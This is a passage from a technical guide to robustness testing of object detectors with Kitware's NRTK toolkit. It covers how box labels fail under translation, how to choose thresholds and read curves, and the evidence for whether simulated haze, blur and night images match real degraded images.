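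Haze and blur leave every object where it was. If a perturbation shifts the image 20 pixels to the right, the reference boxes have to move too, or the metric will compare detections with boxes in the wrong places. NRTK's *RandomTranslationPerturber* describes a perturber that moves the boxes with the image. However, according to NRTK's *MAITEObjectDetectionAugmentation*, the adapter only rescales boxes when the image changes size and does not support cropping, translation or rotation of labels.

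That limit probably explains some results in NRTK's *Demonstrating Affine Transformations*. With random shifts, the score drops to 0 once the maximum shift passes about 20 pixels. Leaving the ground-truth boxes unmoved would be enough to produce this drop. Moving a 32-pixel square box 6 pixels right and 6 pixels down brings its IoU with the original position below 0.5, and 18 pixels each way does the same to a 96-pixel box, so a detector could find every car in its new position and still score 0. Kitware suggests that the black space left by the shift may be the cause, but shifts of 20 pixels in both directions would blacken less than 6% of this picture.

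The other sweeps in that notebook fit the same explanation. The score falls below 0.2 at a rotation of about 30 degrees and returns to 1.0 at 360. With cropping, it reaches 0 even when 85% of the picture remains. When Kitware enlarges the image, which the adapter does support, the score stays fairly stable.

The identity check can't detect this problem because it doesn't move anything in the image. To test for it, the tester can have `evaluate` return the altered data and draw the returned boxes on a shifted image. If the boxes miss the objects, the tester can write an augmentation that passes the boxes to the perturber directly, or leave out shifts, rotations and crops.

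### Using labelled images and a larger dataset

Replacing the model's own detections with hand-drawn labels turns the test into a measure of accuracy. The score on clean images will then usually be below 1.0. If it falls from 0.60 on clean images to 0.45 in haze, the tester knows both how accurate the detector was and how much accuracy it lost. Comparing two models requires these labels, because otherwise each model would be scored against its own detections. The class names in the labels also have to match the model's. For example, VisDrone labels vans separately from cars, but YOLO11n has no class for vans, so the tester must decide which labels to merge before scoring.

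RichardWebster and Veenhuis use one image to keep the demonstration short and recommend a more representative set for a real analysis. With a larger dataset, `evaluate` runs once per strength over all the images, and a single motorcycle no longer determines a quarter of the score. Rare classes can still make the score jump, so the report should state the number of objects in each class.

For a larger set, the pyBSM perturbers also need each image's GSD, which the notebooks store as `img_gsd` in the metadata. Images from different altitudes need different values. According to NRTK, the mAP metric ignores images without labelled objects at the end of a batch but counts them if an image with labels follows. Keeping the images in the same order at every strength prevents this from distorting the comparison.

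YOLO11n, a small detector, took about 60 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor in the webinar. Running it on 1,000 images at 30 strengths each would therefore take about half an hour, plus the time to alter the images.

To see how much the result depends on the choice of images, the tester can recompute the score on many random resamples of the dataset. Frames from the same flight should stay together in each resample because they often show the same cars, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

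### Reading the curves

A plot of score against perturbation strength shows how the model loses performance. Kitware reads a steep drop as a sign of sensitivity and a gradual decline as a sign of robustness. Sudden drops, or cliffs, are more worrying because a small change in conditions can cause a large loss. On a small dataset, the tester should check whether the cliff comes from just one rare object disappearing.

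The spacing of the test values can hide a sharp drop in performance. In the NRTK notebook on vibration, Kitware tests 30 angles from 1.7e-14 to 5e-4 radians, each about 2.3 times the one before. The last two are 2.2e-4 and 5e-4, so the test skips 3e-4, which Kitware elsewhere calls light vibration. Most of the other values are far too small to matter. A dozen values between 1e-5 and 5e-4 would have shown more.

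A score can fall again after a plateau, although Kitware takes a plateau to mean that the model's performance can't get any worse. In the NRTK notebook on poor focus, the score stays at about 0.95 or higher up to a blur setting of 0.0002, levels off near 0.2 between 0.0005 and 0.0012, where the detector still finds some objects, and then drops to 0. Detections of trucks and the motorcycle disappear more abruptly than those of cars and people, so the scores for each class help explain the shape of the curve.

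Sometimes the score rises again as the perturbation gets stronger. Kitware suggests that the model may have overfitted to certain conditions. A perturber outside its usable range or a lucky arrangement of droplets can also cause this, so the tester should first look at the images and repeat the run with other seeds.

When two models' curves cross, neither is better in all conditions. Suppose model A leads on clear images but model B leads once the haze factor passes 0.8. A may be the better choice for a camera that rarely operates in fog, and B for one in a foggy harbour. The size of the lead also matters, because a difference of 0.01 may have no practical effect even if it is statistically significant.

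### Deciding the acceptable loss in advance

A curve alone doesn't show whether a loss is acceptable. Kitware advises setting the threshold between material and nominal changes before running the test, based on the consequences of errors. Material changes call for mitigation or limits on use, while nominal ones may only need monitoring. A 2% fall in detection accuracy might be nominal for counting vehicles but material for identifying threats.

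Someone who sets the threshold after seeing the curve can easily choose one that the model passes. checkmaite's tutorial uses a threshold of 0.15 and states that the value is arbitrary, picked to look relevant beside the scores. That is harmless in a demonstration, but a real test should not choose its threshold this way.

The limit also has to be specific. "No more than a 5% loss" could mean a fall from 0.60 to 0.57 or from 0.60 to 0.55. A usable requirement specifies the measure, the objects and the conditions, as in "With vibration blur of up to 1.7 pixels, the detector must find at least 90% of the labelled persons that it finds in the clean images." The tester should also write down how many false alarms are acceptable, since a detector can find more people by also marking many places where there is no one.

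## How far the results can be trusted

An NRTK curve is evidence of how a model will perform in the field only if the code does what its documentation describes, the altered images resemble ones a real camera would take, and the model loses about as much accuracy on them as on real degraded images. Each condition can be true without the others. A correctly programmed haze formula may produce images that look nothing like fog, and a detector may make errors because of some detail in convincing artificial fog that real fog doesn't have.

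### What Kitware has checked

Kitware has tested the code far more thoroughly than the realism of the images or the accuracy of the predictions. On its validation page, Kitware gave the status in November 2025, and Kitware revised it in February 2026:

| Aspect | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct algorithms | Verified | Verified |
| Reproducible output | Verified | Verified |
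| Parameter checks | Verified | Verified |
| Integration with other tools | Verified | Verified |
| Operational realism | In progress | In progress |
| Benchmarking on real-world data | In progress | In progress |
| Independent validation | Planned | In progress |

The verified rows are based on ordinary software testing, such as unit tests, range checks and fixed seeds that give the same output every time. Such testing can miss bugs. For example, Kitware published the November table three months before it fixed the factory bug that set some strengths to zero. Range checks also can't establish whether a permitted value suits the camera.

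Work on the open items has been slow. In November, Kitware planned to compare its optical perturbers with real degraded images by December. By February, it had moved the date to March 2026, and it planned to detect people in long-range video and compare simulated distances with real ones. Kitware had also planned to release reproducible benchmarks for every category of perturbation in early 2026, but the February roadmap doesn't include them. Kitware promises to update the roadmap quarterly, but it shipped v1.0.4 in June with the February text.

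Since November, Kitware has been checking the perturbers by measuring how they change a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent images. If the embeddings shift steadily as a perturbation gets stronger, the perturber is behaving consistently. But a steady shift is weak evidence of realism, because a crude blur that matches no real lens would probably cause one too.

NRTK's JATIC maturity rating appears to cover software quality, so a test report shouldn't cite it as evidence that simulated haze resembles real haze. In the release notes for NRTK *v1.0.4*, Kitware reports that the release meets JATIC Maturity Level I under version 1.0 of the programme's standards. Those standards don't appear to be public, and Kitware doesn't say who made the assessment. The changes in the release give some idea of what the level covers. Kitware added nightly tests, a marker for tests of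 required features, minimum hardware requirements and a warning that users run Albumentations at their own risk. It also fixed a bug that could give images in a dataset the wrong names.

### "Validated" by whom?

In the abstract of a 2024 conference talk, listed in *SPIE Defense + Commercial Sensing 2024* (2024), Kitware introduced NRTK as a platform for "validated scene- and sensor-specific perturbations". The work behind the talk tested detectors on satellite and drone images while varying settings such as focal length and aperture diameter. The abstract gives no scores and mentions no comparison with photographs taken through the lenses being simulated. A year and a half later, Kitware was listing operational realism as unfinished, a weaker claim that is safer to rely on.

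At the same conference, Kitware's Anthony Hoogs acknowledged that the realism of generated images is difficult to assess. He also claims in his abstract, again without figures, that augmenting a dataset with NRTK works better than random pixel changes or AI-generated images. Even figures showing a gain in training wouldn't validate NRTK for testing, because unrealistic variety can help a model learn, while test images need to cause the same failures as real ones.

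In November 2025, Kitware described independent validation as external research partnerships and peer review. By February the entry listed three conference presentations instead, all by Kitware staff:

- **Water droplets.** Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) lists nine authors for this study, including both NRTK maintainers. They used maritime and aerial images that aren't public and presented the work in a restricted session. The public abstract contains no results.
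- **Sensor changes in overhead images.** Kitware applied the pyBSM perturbers to RarePlanes, a public dataset, and to non-public wide-area motion imagery, in which one airborne camera films a very large area. Hoogs gave a five-minute talk under the same title in May, but the summary in Kitware's *GEOINT Symposium 2026* (2026) has no numbers.
- **Generated changes to driving images.** This study used BDD100K, a public collection of road scenes, and a paper with published scores appears to have come out of it.

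None of these results are independent in the usual sense, because the tool's developers chose the data, the conditions and what to publish. Developers can still test their own tool carefully, and peer review makes such work more credible. An outside group could repeat at least the RarePlanes half of the sensor study if Kitware released its settings and scores.

### Synthetic night against real night

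*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) is the paper with published scores. Its seven authors, who all work at Kitware, asked whether synthetic night images can substitute for real ones when a test set contains mostly daytime pictures.

They used two tasks, deciding whether a trail-camera picture contains an animal and detecting objects in BDD100K. For each task they trained one model on day pictures and another on day and night pictures. They then used a generative model, CycleGAN-Turbo, to turn day pictures into night ones, and compared the models' scores on these with their scores on real night pictures.

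The control experiment swapped the generators between the two datasets. Trail cameras mostly take grey infrared pictures at night, while the road pictures stay in colour, so each dataset received the wrong kind of night image. Scores for the animal task are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores for road scenes are mAP@50.

| Task and training images | Real day | Synthetic night | Night from wrong generator | Real night |
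|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, day only | 0.711 | 0.100 | 0.282 | 0.073 |
| Animals, day and night | 0.694 | 0.452 | 0.341 | 0.445 |
| Road scenes, day only | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.354 |
| Road scenes, day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.409 | 0.411 |

With the right generator, every score on synthetic images is within 0.03 of the score on real ones. This is encouraging, especially for the animal classifier trained only on day images, whose score falls sharply on both.

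The control makes the road result harder to interpret. Night images from the wrong generator gave almost the same detection scores as real night images, although their embeddings were further from real night than those of the original day images. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that their embedding measure may miss the fine detail that detectors need. Alternatively, these detectors' scores may fall by about the same amount under many kinds of darkening. In either case, matching scores don't prove that the generated images are realistic.

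The two models also ranked in the right order on the synthetic images, but that order was easy to predict because there were only two and one had trained on night images.

The generator also had to be trained on real night images, so a tester without any could not use the method. These images didn't have to show the same scenes as the day images, and a tester who had unlabelled ones could use the method to avoid labelling them. Hashemi and colleagues found that general image generators with handwritten prompts performed very poorly for testing. For rain and snow, their own method often did little more than darken the sky and the overall scene, and they report no detection scores for those conditions.

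The study doesn't test NRTK's physics-based perturbers. Hashemi and colleagues describe NRTK as poorly suited to changes such as day to night. None of the three studies provides a public comparison with real images for lens, vibration or turbulence effects.

### What outside research adds

Researchers have tested models on artificially corrupted images for years. ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies a fixed set of corruptions at graded strengths, made the practice common. For *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes carried over little, if at all, to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs or video frames.

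That is a strong reason not to treat an NRTK score as a measure of general robustness. It is weaker evidence against using the score to predict performance under the specific condition being simulated. Results on artificially blurred images may not predict performance on a new set of photographs, but they may still predict the effect of a badly focused lens. Von Bernuth and colleagues added snow and fog to images using three-dimensional reconstructions of the scenes, and found that detection worsened about as much as it did in real bad weather.

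*AegisBench* (2026), an audit of detectors for aerial search and rescue, cites earlier evidence that corruptions based on scene geometry expose failures that flat image filters miss. NRTK's haze perturber is a flat filter unless the tester supplies a depth map.

Much of the work on simulated conditions is never tested on real ones. In *How to Augment for Atmospheric Turbulence Effects on Thermal Adapted Object Detection*, Uzun and Akagündüz (2024) trained three detectors on simulated turbulence and found that they performed better on turbulent test images. Those test images were also simulated, so the result can't show whether the training would help in real turbulence, or whether the test predicts performance there.

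NRTK cannot simulate some other kinds of change. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) introduces datasets for testing detectors across climate zones, disasters and regions. A detector trained on one region may fail in another because the buildings look different, and adding blur or haze to test images will not reveal that weakness.

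### The documented limits

Kitware is fairly open about what NRTK doesn't cover. The toolkit is designed mainly for still images and for classification and detection, and most of its examples use aerial images. The default settings assume a visible-light colour camera.

That last assumption can cause large errors. Uzun and Akagündüz simulated a thermal camera at a wavelength of 10.5 µm, about 18 times the middle of NRTK's default visible range. Diffraction blur grows in proportion to wavelength, so a tester who kept the defaults would simulate only about one-eighteenth of the correct diffraction blur. Kitware says that infrared, radar and hyperspectral sensors need suitable optical parameters and that NRTK doesn't provide the full physics for all of them. Radar forms images without a lens, so it is hard to see which optical parameters would help.

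Combined conditions are another weak point. Kitware warns that perturbations applied one after another may differ from effects that occur together. In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) tested seven programs that work out a camera's position from its images, and found that night and fog together harmed performance much more than either alone. But they also simulated the conditions and applied combined effects one after another, so their results don't show how much error this introduces.

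The study by Hefny and colleagues also illustrates how much a small mistake in the simulation can matter. For one program in foggy night scenes, a 3-metre change in visibility multiplied the position error by about 93. The study set fog in metres, which at least lets someone compare the simulated limit with a weather report, while NRTK's haze factor doesn't allow that comparison.

### Screening and certification

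Kitware recommends NRTK for early screening, finding possible failure modes, comparing models and weighing camera cost against performance. It tells users to add operational data for final deployment decisions, safety-critical systems and unfamiliar environments. It rules out using NRTK for regulatory certification or compliance, for precise predictions of field performance, or as the only validation of a model.

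The webinar's story of an engineer certifying a drone's detector is hard to reconcile with this. But RichardWebster and Veenhuis also say that NRTK complements field data, and the scenario only makes sense if read that way. The haze sweep can help the engineer decide which flights to make, but a certificate approving the detector "up to haze factor 1.5" would be the kind of prediction that Kitware rules out.

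NRTK can be useful for screening without being precise, provided that the weaknesses it finds in simulation match real ones more often than they would by chance. If a detector fails under slight simulated vibration but copes with heavy haze, the team should test vibration first, and at that stage it hardly matters whether the real loss will be 20% or 40%. If the match is no better than chance, the team will use its flying hours to test the wrong conditions.

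The team also has to test some of the conditions that looked harmless in simulation. Suppose the simulated fog is milder than real fog and the detector passes. If the team follows up only on failures, it will never fly in fog and so won't discover the mistake.

Comparing models requires more of the simulation than screening does, because the models must rank in the same order under real conditions as under simulated ones. If simulated fog lowers model A's score by 0.10 and model B's by 0.15, but real fog lowers A's by 0.15 and B's by 0.10, a buyer who needs a detector for fog may choose the wrong one, even though the simulation correctly showed that fog lowers both scores. Choosing between two cameras carries the same risk.

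### Checking the simulation against real images

A team with some real degraded images can find out how well the simulation works for its own camera:

1. Collect labelled images taken in the bad condition, with records of the camera settings and weather. Collect clean images of similar scenes from the same camera.
2. Set the perturber from those records and apply it to the clean images, without adjusting it after seeing the scores.
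3. Run several models on the clean, simulated and real degraded images.
4. Compare each model's loss in the simulation with its real loss, then compare the order of the models.

Suppose one model scores 0.60 on clean images, 0.48 in simulated haze and 0.42 in real haze. The simulated loss of 0.12 is two-thirds of the real loss of 0.18. The tester can allow for this if the ratio is about the same for the other models, but no single correction will work if the simulated loss is two-thirds of the real loss for one model and double the real loss for the next.

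Two models are too few to check whether simulated haze ranks models in the same order as real haze, since a guess would be right half the time. Five models give ten pairs to compare. The tester should rank them by how much accuracy they lose as well as by score, because the most accurate model on clean images will often stay ahead in haze, and matching score rankings may only reflect that original order. The tester should also check which objects each kind of haze hides, since the losses could be equal by coincidence if real haze hides distant people and simulated haze hides nearby trucks.

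Poor focus is an easy condition to start with. A tester can photograph a parked car, turn the focus ring and photograph it again to get a clean and a degraded picture of the same scene. A fixed camera near a weather station can provide similar pairs for fog. For drones, AegisBench points to HazyDet, a dataset that contains both synthetic haze and real foggy photographs. Anyone using it should check what information it includes about the camera and the weather.

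Weather records can't supply the haze factor, so the tester can instead choose the factor that reproduces one model's real loss, then check whether it predicts the other models' losses on a separate set of images.
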